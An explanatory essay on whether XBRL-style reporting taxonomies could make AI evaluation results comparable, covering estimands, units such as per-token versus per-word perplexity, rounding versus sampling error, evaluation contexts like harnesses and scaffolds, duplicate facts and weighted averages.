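# A shared taxonomy for AI evaluation reports: what XBRL-style definitions can and cannot make comparable

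## AI evaluation reports and the XBRL way of reporting

An AI evaluation is a test of what an AI model can do, or of what it will do when someone asks it for something harmful. In the simplest kind, someone writes a set of test items, such as 200 chemistry questions with known answers. Software called a harness sends the questions to the model and collects the replies. A grader marks each reply correct or incorrect, and the harness computes a score, usually the share of questions the model got right. The test is a benchmark when many developers run the same items with the same scoring rule to compare their models.

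Evaluators have more choices to make than the comparison with an exam suggests. The grader can be a rule that checks for the letter C, a human expert, or a second AI model with marking instructions. A model may also answer the same question differently on different runs. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, therefore distinguishes a task (one test, with its inputs and success criteria) from a trial (one attempt at the task), and its engineers run several trials of each task. Success criteria can also be wrong. The same engineers describe a model that "failed" a test as written although it had found a better solution for the user.

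Automatically marked exams are only part of the field. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, excludes two other kinds of evaluation from its best-practice guide for automated evaluations. In safeguard testing, or red teaming, testers attack the model to try to elicit harmful behaviour. In agentic evaluations, the model uses tools to work through a long task. Someone has to build a scaffold for this, meaning the tools, prompts and control loop that let the model act, see the result and act again, and a poor scaffold can make the model look less capable than it is.

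Developers publish many of their results in system cards, which some call model cards or model reports. These come out with a new model and cover its abilities, risks and tests. Researchers publish papers, and leaderboards rank many models in one public table. System cards let outsiders check the evidence behind a developer's safety claims, as *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations* (2025) points out, and some developers also give details privately to national AI safety institutes. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) counts evaluators, developers and buyers of AI systems among those who need to understand the numbers. Partnership on AI's *Investors need better information about how companies are using AI* adds investors, who get yet another kind of document.

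Most of these readers want to compare models. A hospital wants to know which of two models makes fewer mistakes, and a government institute wants to know whether this year's model is more dangerous than last year's. Such comparisons are difficult. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* attributes this difficulty to inconsistent reporting formats and test settings, and NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a notice from early 2026, describes consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge".

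### XBRL

Many readers get company accounts in XBRL, the Extensible Business Reporting Language, a format built for this sort of comparison. XBRL is a standard for writing business reports so that software can identify each number and what it refers to. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants began the work and in 1998 founded XBRL International, the consortium that now maintains the standard. The standard is still based on version 2.1, from 2003.

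Regulators then spread XBRL by requiring it. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees companies with publicly traded shares, phased it in from the late 2000s, starting with the largest companies. The British tax authority and Singapore's company registrar also require it. XBRL US's *Artificial intelligence thrives on structure* (2025) describes the American record as 20 years of data from banks, utilities, investment managers and public companies.

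The smallest piece of an XBRL report is a fact. XBRL International's *XBRL Essentials* uses the example of a company, Acme Inc., that made a profit of $10m in 2013. Taken apart, the fact looks like this:

- value: 10 million
- concept: profit
- unit: US dollars
- period: 2013
- entity: Acme Inc.

The important line is the second, where "Profit" points to a concept defined once for everybody in the taxonomy, a published collection of concepts. If a thousand companies point to the same entry, an analyst's software can gather their profits without anyone reading the reports. When the taxonomy lacks a concept a company needs, many regulators let the company add its own, called an extension.

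This structure also works for facts that aren't about money. XBRL International (2026) reported that the US energy regulator adopted a version of the standard in April 2026 for quarterly reports on electricity. An AI evaluation result could follow the same pattern. In a hypothetical example, the value is 70, the concept is "share of test questions answered correctly", the unit is per cent, and the entity is a particular version of a particular model. The other test conditions, such as the number of attempts, would need their own fields.

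Supporters of this design hoped it would make accounts comparable across companies. Whether it could do the same for AI results across developers depends on what "comparable" means, and the everyday sense of the word is too loose to settle that.

### When two numbers are comparable

Two numbers are comparable when they estimate the same quantity. A shared name does not guarantee that, and neither does a shared format.

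Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, explain the point with a medical trial. Suppose 65% of patients on a new treatment survive for three years, against 40% on the standard one. That is at least the right kind of evidence that the new treatment is better. But if the 65% were the share alive after two years, and the 40% the share alive after three, no competent reader would accept the comparison. Both numbers would still be survival rates given as percentages, so a format with a single "survival rate" concept would allow both to be reported under it.

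Statisticians use the word "estimand" for the quantity that a reported number estimates. In the trial, the estimand is the three-year survival rate among all the patients for whom doctors might prescribe the treatment, and the 65% is an estimate of it from the people who took part. Each AI model has its own success rate, so the estimand has to be a function of the model. Let $\alpha(L)$ be the probability that model $L$ succeeds on a randomly chosen item under stated conditions. We can compare models A and B by comparing $\alpha(A)$ with $\alpha(B)$, but only if $\alpha$ is defined the same way for both and nothing changes except the model. If A had ten attempts at each item and B had one, $\alpha$ would stand for two different functions.

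Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for a meaningful comparison of attack success rates, the share of harmful requests for which an attack on a model is judged to have worked. Conceptual coherence requires that it make sense to compare the two estimands, the quantities being estimated. Measurement validity requires that each reported rate be a sound estimate of its estimand. A larger sample narrows the margin of error but doesn't help meet either condition.

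Even an ordinary exam score has more than one possible estimand. In a 2026 report on the statistics of benchmarks, NIST separates benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. The first is how well the model does on the questions in the benchmark. The second is how well it would do on the wider population of questions that they stand for. If the benchmark has $n$ questions and the model answers question $i$ correctly with probability $p_i$ on any one run, the two are

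$$A_{\text{benchmark}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i \qquad\text{and}\qquad A_{\text{generalized}} = \mathbb{E}_{q \sim Q}\,[\,p_q\,],$$

where $Q$ is the wider population.

Suppose a model always gives the same answer to the same question and gets 140 of the 200 chemistry questions right. Its benchmark accuracy is 70%, with no margin of error. Its generalized accuracy is also about 70%, but if the 200 questions are a random draw from $Q$, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.7 \times 0.3 / 200} \approx 0.032$, and the 95% interval runs from roughly 64% to 76%. A second model that also never varies its answers and gets 144 right is better on these 200 questions, but four extra correct answers are too few to establish whether it is better at chemistry questions of this sort.

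According to a summary by Future Ethics, NIST's report finds that evaluations conflate the two quantities and often calculate the published margins of error with a method that does not fit the quantity being measured. NIST proposes a family of statistical models that can separate the difficulty of the questions from the inconsistency of an AI model's answers. Its researchers tested this approach on 22 leading AI models and three benchmarks.

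Comparable numbers can still be poor evidence for a conclusion. Three-year survival rates, for example, leave out side effects and cost. A model that refuses more harmful requests than another may or may not be the safer product, depending on what "safer" is supposed to cover. Social scientists have a useful way to separate such disputes about the idea behind a number from disputes about the number itself.

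### From an idea to a number

In 2001 the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier described four levels of measurement for concepts such as democracy, which people often use but define differently. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) adapted the scheme to generative AI in *Position*, and Chouldechova's group, which overlaps with theirs, applied it to red teaming.

Wallach and colleagues work through the case of a tester who wants to measure how far a chatbot's replies demean social groups. The first level is a background idea, broad enough to cover every group and every notion of what demeans people. The tester narrows this to a precise definition by choosing the groups, such as women and people with disabilities, and naming things an observer could find in a text, such as a sentence that equates a group with an animal or a disease. The tester must also define how the findings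 combine, in this case by simple addition. The tester then sets the measuring procedure, which covers who reads the replies, what guidelines they follow, and how the software adds up their counts. Running the procedure on a set of replies gives the last level, a number.

The scheme is useful because it separates complaints about the definition from complaints about the code that applies it. A disabled reader might object that the list of patterns leaves out the habit of calling disabled people "inspirational". More careful counting won't resolve that objection, because the definition itself has to change. An auditor might instead find a bug that drops one pattern from the total, and then someone has to fix the code but the definition can stay as it is. Many people can usefully debate the definition, while the code is mostly a matter for engineers. This is one reason Wallach and colleagues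 want the definition written down separately, where others can get at it.

Testers often go from a loose idea straight to a procedure without fully defining what they want to measure. For mathematical reasoning, the benchmark MATH starts from "problem-solving abilities" and FrontierMath from what AI might contribute to mathematical research. Wallach and colleagues find no complete definition behind such tests, only hints of one in the choice of problems and the scoring. The same problem arises in measuring how much of its training data a model repeats word for word. If one laboratory counts a run of 30 tokens (the word fragments that models process) as a repetition and another requires 50, they will publish different measures under the same name.

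A reporting format controls each level to a different degree. The example in the table is a jailbreak test, in which testers try to persuade a model to help with something harmful that it would otherwise refuse.

| Level | In a jailbreak test | What a reporting format can do |
|---|---|---|
| Background idea | Whether the model is safe | Nothing; the idea lies outside the file |
| Precise definition | Which replies count as harmful, which kinds of request matter, what the attacker may do | Store the definition or point to it |
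| Measuring procedure | The requests, the attack, the model's settings, the grader | Demand an entry for each choice and reject a file without one |
| Number | An attack success rate of 40% | Fix the type and unit, and catch impossible values |

A format can enforce disclosure on the last two rows. If a valid file must state the number of attempts, software can separate ten-attempt results from one-attempt results before anyone draws a conclusion. On the second row, a format can only record the definition a tester used. Chouldechova and colleagues imagine a tester who defines an undesirable reply as one that contains the word "hibiscus". This definition is precise enough for a taxonomy to include and for every developer to report against, but the results would be worthless even though they were comparable. A real entry would more likely contain a sentence like "the response provides meaningful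 help with a harmful task", which each laboratory would interpret differently.

Scores on a test can be comparable without a shared definition of what it measures if every developer uses the same items, harness and grader, every other detail of the procedure is identical, and the grader is equally reliable on every model. This is roughly how benchmarks work. However, Chouldechova and colleagues show that the same grader can make more mistakes on one model's answers than on another's, so that two equally safe models get different scores. Detecting this requires a definition of success that is independent of the grader.

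Accounting had standard definitions before it had XBRL. O'Reilly (2025), in *One Year Later*, recounts how, after the crash of 1929, an American accountants' institute proposed the term "generally accepted accounting principles" for practices that businesses had already worked out for themselves. Laws passed in 1933 and 1934 required companies to report in a standard form but left the details to the profession, and in 1973 a single body, the Financial Accounting Standards Board, took over the task. XBRL International started 25 years later, so the people who wrote the first taxonomies could cite an existing rulebook for the meaning of "profit" or "assets". Most of what AI evaluations measure has no such rulebook, and a taxonomy would have to be developed alongside the definitions or before them.

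### Has anyone proposed it?

Nobody appears to have published or proposed an XBRL taxonomy for AI evaluation results, so any mapping from XBRL to AI scores is hypothetical for now. The XBRL organisations do write about AI, but they focus on its use in analysing tagged data. XBRL US argues that tagged accounts make AI analysis more accurate, and XBRL International's *Making data AI ready with XBRL* is also about giving machines cleaner financial data.

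The closest proposal comes from the AI Disclosures Project at the Social Science Research Council, an American non-profit. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O’Reilly and colleagues, 2025) calls for the SEC to add a standing section on AI to companies' annual filings, tagged in Inline XBRL, a variant that people can read as an ordinary web page. The section would cover how a company uses AI, who oversees it and what could go wrong. It would deliberately leave out capability scores, because the group wants companies to report how AI affects their operations, customers and earnings. The paper lists jailbreak rates among the internal indicators that companies would not have to publish, but whose sudden movement might prompt a company to consider whether it has something to disclose.

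Shared schemas for AI results already exist outside XBRL, and radiologists have made some progress towards a full taxonomy. *AI metrics taxonomy aims to standardise medical evaluation*, an article about a 2026 report in *Radiology: Artificial Intelligence*, describes a machine-readable vocabulary of 207 measures of AI performance. A shared entry for a measure can settle its formula without settling which patients and scans go into it.

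The wider analogy with accounting is older. In *You Can't Regulate What You Don't Understand* (2023), the technology publisher Tim O'Reilly called for an AI equivalent of accounting principles, with a standards body to write them, a regulator to enforce them and auditors to check the reports. He wanted to start with the measures that AI companies already use to manage their systems, since medieval merchants had devised bookkeeping for their own use long before any government required it. The AI Disclosures Project, which he co-directs, set out to develop this proposal. In the foreword to O'Reilly's 2025 essay, the project admitted that it had struggled in its first year to create a standard language for such a new technology, and that "we didn't get very far initially". It has since turned to the logs and monitoring data that companies already collect.

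## Values, units and contexts: recording a score so that it can be compared

Software can gather comparable numbers only if each fact records what was measured and under which conditions. XBRL splits this information into a typed value, a unit, a stated rounding and a context, with rules for each. Most of these rules would also work for test scores. They work less well when a score depends on chance, because they suit companies that know their exact figures and only round them. The AI facts shown below in XBRL form are invented examples.

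### Values and types

Each concept in an XBRL taxonomy has a datatype, such as a decimal number, a date, a piece of text or a choice from a fixed list. Software can reject a filed value that doesn't fit the type. A concept for the share of test questions answered correctly could require a number from 0 to 1, so a developer could not report "high" or 140.

XBRL International treats 1, 1.0 and 1.00 as the same value, so a developer cannot indicate more precision by writing 80.0% instead of 80%. The fact records precision separately from the value.

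Taxonomy authors can also allow a fact to be "nil", meaning empty rather than zero. The difference matters for AI results because a model that got every question wrong has a score of 0, while a model that nobody tested has no score. The two are easy to mix up. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) describes a shared format for AI evaluation results and a public collection of more than 200,000 of them. When the project's software imports individual answers from one popular harness and finds no numeric score for an answer, it enters 0.0 and marks the answer as wrong, so a lost score would count against the model.

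A number of the right type can still be misread. Batzner and colleagues point out that 0.31 is a good score on a test of toxic language, where lower is better, but a poor one on a coding test. Their format therefore records whether higher or lower scores are better on each measure, along with the measure's type and range.

### Units and the perplexity problem

A numeric fact in XBRL can have a simple unit, such as US dollars, or a ratio of units, such as dollars per share. XBRL International's *Precision, Decimals and Units 1.0* (2008) cites the underlying specification's rule that a filer must report 75% as the pure number 0.75, not as 75. A developer would therefore file the 70% from the earlier chemistry example as 0.70. The consortium is reviewing this guidance note and does not currently endorse it.

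This prevents one kind of confusion, but units do little to distinguish most AI results. Accuracy, attack success rate and the share of requests a model refuses are all pure numbers, so readers can tell them apart only by the concept.

Perplexity, a measure of how well a language model predicts a text, is an exception. The model reads the text piece by piece and assigns a probability to every possible next piece. The less probability it gave to the piece that came next, the higher its loss. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so a perplexity of 5 means the model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among five equally likely options.

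The trouble is that people average the loss over different things. Engineers who compress models, to make them smaller and cheaper to run, often use perplexity on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, to see how much quality they have lost. The scripts that came with GPTQ, a well-known compression method, divide the loss by the number of tokens. The LM Evaluation Harness, which many researchers use, divides it by the number of words or bytes. If $\mathcal{L}$ is the total loss on the text, the token and word versions are

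$$\text{PPL}_{\text{token}} = e^{\mathcal{L}/N_{\text{tokens}}} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \text{PPL}_{\text{word}} = e^{\mathcal{L}/N_{\text{words}}}.$$

Batzner and colleagues report two perplexities for Meta's open model Llama-2-7B, 5.4687 per token and 8.7939 per word, both calculated from the same total loss. An engineer who took the per-token figure from a paper and got the per-word figure from testing a compressed copy of the model would wrongly conclude that compression had made it much worse.

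The logarithms explain the gap. Taking the logarithm of each perplexity gives back the average loss, and dividing one average by the other cancels $\mathcal{L}$:

$$\frac{\ln 8.7939}{\ln 5.4687} = \frac{\mathcal{L}/N_{\text{words}}}{\mathcal{L}/N_{\text{tokens}}} = \frac{N_{\text{tokens}}}{N_{\text{words}}} \approx \frac{2.174}{1.699} \approx 1.28.$$

So the model's tokenizer, the software that cuts text into tokens, produced about 1.28 tokens per word, and both perplexities are correct. If each fact included its unit, such as "loss per token" or "loss per word", readers wouldn't have to choose between them. A reader who also had the token and word counts could convert one into the other.

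Naming the unit resolves the conflict between two numbers for one model, but it doesn't make per-token figures comparable across models, because each model family splits text into tokens differently. OPT-6.7B, an older Meta model, has a perplexity of 10.8605 per token and 12.2907 per word, which implies only about 1.05 tokens per word. Its loss is 40% higher than Llama's per token but only 15% higher per word. Words or bytes are better units for comparing models, since the text has the same number of them whichever model is used.

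Batzner's group stores word perplexity and byte perplexity under separate names, which in XBRL terms makes them two concepts instead of one concept with two units. Either choice prevents the numbers from being mixed up. Using one concept with two units is neater where a known conversion exists, but only if everyone uses the same list of units. The XBRL guidance note warns that companies without a shared list have mixed millions of barrels of oil, billions of barrels, and "barrels of oil equivalent", which measures energy.

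### Rounding is not sampling error

Numeric facts in XBRL also have a property called "decimals", which records how the number was rounded. A company that rounds to the nearest million enters −6, and one that rounds to the nearest cent enters 2. The entry INF, for infinity, means that the number is exact. XBRL International explains that the property gives the range of values that the original could have had, so a revenue reported as 5,000,000 with decimals of −6 could have been anything from 4.5 to 5.5 million. People often mistake the property for an instruction to scale the number or display it in a certain way.

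Suppose a developer reports that a model scored 80% on a 200-question test and enters 0.80 with a decimals value of 2. This means the score before rounding was between 79.5% and 80.5%. If the model got exactly 160 questions right, the developer could instead set decimals to INF, which marks the value as exact. That would be correct, but it would not indicate how the model would do on other questions of the same sort. If the 200 questions are a random sample of such questions, the formula from the earlier chemistry example gives a standard error of about 2.8 percentage points and a 95% interval from roughly 74.5% to 85.5%.

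Sampling error therefore needs two separate facts, one for the standard error and one for the number of questions, both with the same context as the score. Batzner and colleagues provide fields for standard errors, confidence intervals and sample sizes. The definition of the error would also have to specify the quantity being estimated, which for the 2.8 points is NIST's generalized accuracy.

### Contexts

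The context records what a fact applies to. XBRL has two built-in fields for this, entity and period. The entity is usually a company, with an identifier from a named scheme such as a national register. The period is either a moment or a stretch of time, depending on the concept. For example, a company reports its cash as of 31 December and its profit over a year.

Taxonomy authors can add further fields, called dimensions. An explicit dimension has a list of permitted members, such as the regions in which a company sells. A typed dimension accepts any value of the right datatype, such as a contract number.

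XBRL's entity and period fields need some adjustment for AI results. XBRL International intends the entity field for legal entities, so putting the developer there and giving the model version its own dimension would be cleaner than treating the model as the entity. A model whose weights never change should have the same accuracy in March as in May, and XBRL lets the filer omit the period for such facts. But the date is useful for a model that people can only reach through a company's servers, because the company may change the software around the model without renaming the model.

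The table shows one complete fact about a fictional model. The lower part lists the conditions an evaluator would have to record before anyone could repeat the test or compare the result with another.

| Part of the fact | Kind of entry | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Value | Decimal number | 0.80 |
| Decimals | Whole number or INF | INF |
| Concept | From the taxonomy | Share of test questions answered correctly |
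| Unit | From a list | None (pure number) |
| Entity | Identifier | Example Labs |
| Period | Date | 3 November 2026 |
| Model version | Free value | Example-4, release of 15 October 2026 |
| Tools | Listed members | None |
| Safeguards | Listed members | On |
| Harness | Free value | ExampleHarness 2.1 |
| Dataset version | Free value | Chemistry-200, release 3 |
| Prompt | Free value | Template 7, no worked examples |
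| Sampling settings | Free values | Temperature 0.7 |
| Attempts | Whole number | 1 |
| Budget | Number with a unit | 4,000 tokens per question |
| Scaffold | Free value | None |
| Grader | Listed members | Rule that compares answer letters |

Temperature controls how much randomness goes into the model's choice of words. A full taxonomy would give it its own dimension, alongside dimensions for the other sampling settings. The safeguards entry helps readers interpret a low score on, say, a biology test. The model may have refused to answer if safeguards were on, but it probably didn't know the answers if they were off.

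Free-text values make one model look like several when people spell its name differently. The *Every Eval Ever* collection lists 610 results for "Claude-3.5-Sonnet" and 604 for "Claude 3.5 Sonnet" as if they were separate models. A list of permitted members would prevent this, but someone would have to update it whenever a company released a model.

Even a correct dataset name may not identify which examples were used. Batzner and colleagues reran a test in which models match product listings, using the same files and recipe as the official run. A newer version of a common data-handling library had put the rows in a different order, so the recipe picked different examples. Each run had 1,000 examples, numbered in the same way, but none appeared in both. The group discovered this because its software computes a fingerprint from the text of each question. A dataset entry could include such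 a fingerprint.

The budget entry should contain the limit the evaluator set in advance. The amount actually used is a result, so it belongs in a separate fact with the same context. On CocoaBench, a test of AI agents, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 45.1% with each of two scaffolds, but one cost an average of 70 cents per task and the other a dollar.

Evaluators should not copy XBRL's use of default members. An explicit dimension can have a default member, and a filer who means the default leaves the dimension out. This is usually harmless in company accounts because the default is the total, so revenue with no region attached is revenue from everywhere. When a test score has no temperature attached, the evaluator probably didn't record the temperature, and the score is not a total over all temperatures. Batzner's group has contributors mark a missing setting as missing, so that nobody later fills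 it in with an assumption.

### Duplicate facts

Once facts have full contexts, software can check whether two of them report the same thing. In XBRL, two facts are duplicates if they have the same concept, unit, entity, period and any other dimensions. Companies often report duplicates, for example by giving revenue to the nearest million in the text of a report and to the nearest thousand in a table.

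XBRL International's *Handling Duplicate Facts in XBRL and Inline XBRL 1.0* (2025) sorts duplicates by their values. Complete duplicates have the same value and the same rounding. Consistent duplicates could be the same number rounded differently. Any other pair of numeric duplicates is inconsistent.

The test for consistency compares ranges. For example, 2,500 rounded to the nearest hundred stands for a number between 2,450 and 2,550, and 2,000 rounded to the nearest thousand stands for a number between 1,500 and 2,500. The ranges overlap from 2,450 to 2,500, so the facts are consistent. If two numbers have the same rounding, they must also be identical. Without this condition, 2,000 and 3,000, both rounded to the nearest thousand, would pass because their ranges touch at 2,500.

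Two facts can each be consistent with a third and still contradict each other. For example, 2,000, to the nearest thousand, is consistent with both 1,600 and 2,400, each to the nearest hundred, but 1,600 and 2,400 contradict each other. Software therefore has to look for a range that all the duplicates share. Validators such as Arelle can check this automatically, and Arelle's *Fact Deduplication* lists separate warnings for each class of duplicate.

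The same check would catch careless reporting of AI results. If a system card gave a score as 79.6% in a table and 80% in the summary, the two would be consistent. If the launch announcement then gave it as 81%, the software would flag the figure, because 81% represents a value between 80.5% and 81.5%.

An inconsistent pair of numbers in accounts is almost certainly a mistake, but two careful laboratories can run the same AI test in the same context and get 160 and 156 questions right out of 200. These scores, 80% and 78%, would be inconsistent under XBRL's consistency check, even though chance could easily explain the gap. If the model has an 80% chance of answering each question correctly on any one run, each score has a standard error of 2.8 percentage points, and the difference between them has a standard error of about 4 points.

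If the model always gives the same answer to the same question, chance can't explain even a 2-point gap, and the laboratories must have done something differently. The check therefore has to account for the sampling settings. When Batzner and colleagues reran WikiFact, a test of factual knowledge in which the models' output is partly random, about 92% of the individual scores matched the official ones, which is in line with what random sampling would produce.

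An AI taxonomy would need a class of duplicates that XBRL lacks, for values whose difference could be due to chance. Batzner's group avoids having to classify such values by giving each run its own identifier. Its software warns contributors about likely duplicates but accepts them, and the maintainers don't decide which of two valid runs is right. They also keep separate records for results from different evaluation harnesses, such as those behind a well-known dispute over one model's score on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam.

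### Context or new concept?

Taxonomy designers have to decide which differences between tests to record as dimensions of the context and which call for a separate concept. Revenue in France and revenue in Germany are one concept with two regions, while revenue and profit are two concepts. The distinction is less obvious for AI results. Recording every difference as a dimension puts unlike quantities under one name, but creating a new concept for every difference leaves each laboratory with concepts that nobody else uses.

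One workable rule is to write the definition as a sentence with blanks:

> The score is the probability that [model], run in [harness] with [tools], correctly answers a question from [dataset] in at least one of [number] attempts.

When two tests differ only in how they fill the blanks in a concept's definition, the difference belongs in the context. Any other change to the definition's wording creates a new concept. For example, one attempt and ten attempts are two contexts for the same concept, but the average score over ten attempts is a new concept because the phrase "in at least one of" no longer fits. Replacing one grader with another that applies the same standard changes only the context. Giving half marks for a partly correct answer requires a new concept because it changes what "correct" means.

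The rule works only if the definition is precise. A definition like "how well [model] does on [dataset]" would fit almost any test, so every difference between tests would be recorded only in the context.

Two facts can share a concept and still not be comparable. A comparison of models requires the same entry in every field except the model.

### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the non-profit ARC Prize, is a good test of the rule. The model plays unfamiliar turn-based puzzle games without instructions and must work out the rules and the goal. The score compares the model's actions with those of human players, although it looks like a share of games solved. People can solve every game, yet OpenAI estimated from the play logs that the average human tester would score only 48%.

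In November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at 100%. Faisal (2026) reported in *ARC Prize 2026* that the model reached this score only with a special test setup. On the standard setup it scored 70.3%, according to ARC Prize figures that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

The setups differ in what the model can retain. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which covers the previous version of the model, describes both. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's private reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations instead of cutting them.

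The adapter followed a dispute in July. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explained why an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had done badly. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, so the model had to work out the game again each time it acted. With retained reasoning and condensed conversations, its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI recommended these settings because they match what its customers use. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that it leaves out provider-specific settings to keep the comparison fair.

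By the rule of the blanks, the harness belongs in the context. The games and the scoring are the same in both setups, so 100% and 70.3% are two facts under one concept, and both can be right. ARC Prize similarly describes the Standard harness as a way to compare models under identical conditions, and the adapter as a way to see what a model can do with the features its provider designed for it.

The rule leads to a different result when someone uses the adapter to rank companies, because "Provider Adapter" can mean different software for each provider. The ranking then compares packages, such as OpenAI's model with OpenAI's memory features against a rival's model with the rival's features. To define this comparison, someone would have to replace "model" in the sentence with "model and the memory features its developer supplies", which would create a new concept.

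ARC Prize announced in September that it would label both harness conditions on its leaderboard, and its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* defines the two labels. The separate results table has a single ARC-AGI-3 column with no harness label. It lists GPT-5.6, from July, at 7.78% and GPT-6.2, from November, at 100.00%. The July score comes from the official harness and the November score from the adapter, so the 92-point gap reflects both a better model and a more helpful setup. If the official harness did not change between July and November, the model accounts for about 62 points of the gap.

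Clearly labelled headline scores can differ in more than one field. ARC Prize's headline scores for GPT-6 Astra were 62.7% on the Standard harness and 99.9% with the adapter, a gap of 37 points. The scores also differed in reasoning effort, a setting for how long the model thinks. The first used "max" and the second used "high". When the effort setting was the same with and without the adapter, the adapter added 36 points at "max" and 45 at "high".

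### Scaffolds on CORE-Bench Hard

A scaffold also fills a blank in the definition, but the results from CORE-Bench Hard show how much a score can depend on it. In this test, an agent must reproduce published research findings from the original code and data. Batzner and colleagues compare two scaffolds, Anthropic's Claude Code and the benchmark's own CORE-Agent, on two versions of Claude Opus.

| Model | With Claude Code | With CORE-Agent |
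|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 42.2% | 51.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 77.8% | 42.2% |

Each column is a fair comparison because only the model changes within it. The newer model leads by 36 points with Claude Code but trails by 9 with CORE-Agent. No fixed correction for the scaffold could reconcile these results, because each model does better with a different scaffold.

The smaller gap, 9 points, may be noise. The published percentages are all multiples of 1/45, which suggests that the test has 45 tasks. If the runs are independent, the difference between two scores near 50% on such a test has a standard error of about 10 points, so a 9-point lead is weak evidence. The 36-point lead is nearly four standard errors. We can reasonably conclude that Opus 4.5 does much better than Opus 4.1 with Claude Code, but not that it does worse with CORE-Agent. A taxonomy that recorded the scaffold but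 not the sampling error would make both conclusions look equally sound.

### The cost of detail

Every additional context field makes it less likely that two results will share a context. Five fields with four possible values each give $4^5 = 1{,}024$ contexts, so two laboratories that chose their settings at random would pick the same context about one time in a thousand. The ten conditions in the table from tools to grader, with four values each, would give more than a million contexts.

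Even popular tests have too few results to put many in each of the 1,024 contexts. GPQA, a set of hard science questions, is among the most common benchmarks in the *Every Eval Ever* collection, with 4,662 results. Spread evenly, that would be fewer than five results per context, each from a different model. Laboratories tend to use familiar settings, which puts more results in the same contexts, but most published results leave many of the fields empty, which makes them harder to match.

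Developers could avoid this problem by agreeing on one reference context for each test. Everyone would report a result in that context, and could add results under the settings that suit their model best. ARC Prize's Standard harness already works this way. OpenAI has objected that a setup that treats all models alike may be far from how people use them, and that objection would apply to any reference context.

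A taxonomy could also ignore fields that make little difference to the score, but it is hard to know which ones those are. With the Provider Adapter, GPT-6 Astra scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at all six levels of reasoning effort, and an evaluator who saw only those results might well drop the reasoning-effort field. On the Standard harness, scores at the same six levels ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%, and the model did better with no reasoning effort (35.2%) than with low effort.

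## Linkbases: stating how results relate to one another

A context records what a single fact applies to. Readers of accounts also need to know how facts fit together, for example that gross profit is revenue minus the cost of sales. XBRL taxonomies keep this information in linkbases, files that connect concepts to each other or attach names and sources to them. XBRL International's *XBRL 2.1* (2003), the core specification, defines five kinds: label, reference, presentation, calculation and definition. The AI versions described below are invented.

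### Names, sources and layout

A label link attaches a readable name to a concept. A file may identify a company's total assets as "AssetsTotal", while English readers see "Assets, Total" and German readers see "Vermögenswerte, Gesamt". In an AI taxonomy, "accuracy" and "share of test questions answered correctly" could be two labels for one concept. Software doesn't check whether a label is fair, so a file that labelled a refusal rate "safety score" would still be valid.

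A reference link points to the text that gives a concept its meaning. In the taxonomy for international accounting standards, the concept for cash flow from operating activities points to two paragraphs of IAS 7, the standard on cash flow statements. Paragraph 14 explains where these cash flows come from, and paragraph 18(a) how to calculate them. The link holds only the name of the standard and the paragraph number, so a reader has to look up the text.

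Presentation links arrange concepts in an outline, such as one that lists "prepaid expenses" under "current assets". An AI taxonomy might list a dozen tests under "Cybersecurity". Evaluation Cards, an existing schema for AI results, has a five-level hierarchy. An outline helps people find a result, but two scores under the same heading don't necessarily measure the same thing.

### Calculation links and averages

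A calculation link gives each part of a total a weight. Gross profit has a link to revenue with a weight of 1 and a link to cost of sales with a weight of −1. If a company reports revenue of $10m, cost of sales of $6m and gross profit of $5m, software will flag the error. The links apply only to facts with the same context and unit, so the software won't subtract last year's cost of sales from this year's revenue.

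A total can break down in more than one way. A bank can divide its cash between domestic and foreign branches, or between accounts that pay interest and accounts that don't. Software that added all four figures would count every dollar twice, so taxonomy authors keep each breakdown in its own group of links. The same test questions can likewise be sorted by subject or by difficulty.

Counts of correct answers fit this scheme well, but percentages don't. Suppose a model takes a science test with three subjects:

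| Subject | Questions | Correct answers | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 100 | 90 | 90% |
| Biology | 50 | 30 | 60% |
| Physics | 10 | 3 | 30% |
| All | 160 | 123 | 60% or 76.9% |

If the subjects count equally, the overall score is (90 + 60 + 30) / 3 = 60%. If the questions count equally, it is 123 / 160 = 76.9%. Both averages are legitimate, but they estimate different quantities, so a taxonomy needs a separate concept for each.

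Calculation links can approximate the first average. Each subject's score would need to be a separate concept, because the links don't combine facts from different contexts. Each link would then have a weight of one third. XBRL weights must be decimals, so the taxonomy would have to use a value such as 0.333333, which introduces a tiny error.

For the second average, the weights would be each subject's share of the questions (0.625, 0.3125 and 0.0625). These give the right answer for this release of the test, but they are part of the taxonomy, so everyone who uses it gets the same ones. If the next release has 100 questions in each subject and the model's three percentages stay the same, the average over questions falls to 60%, while the old weights still give 76.9%. A laboratory that leaves out some faulty questions has the same problem on a smaller scale. Fixed weights would not work for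 jailbreak testing, where laboratories often write their own harmful requests.

The calculation has to take the number of questions from the report itself. If $s_k$ is the score in subject $k$ and $n_k$ is the number of questions, the average is

$$\bar{s} = \frac{\sum_k n_k s_k}{\sum_k n_k}.$$

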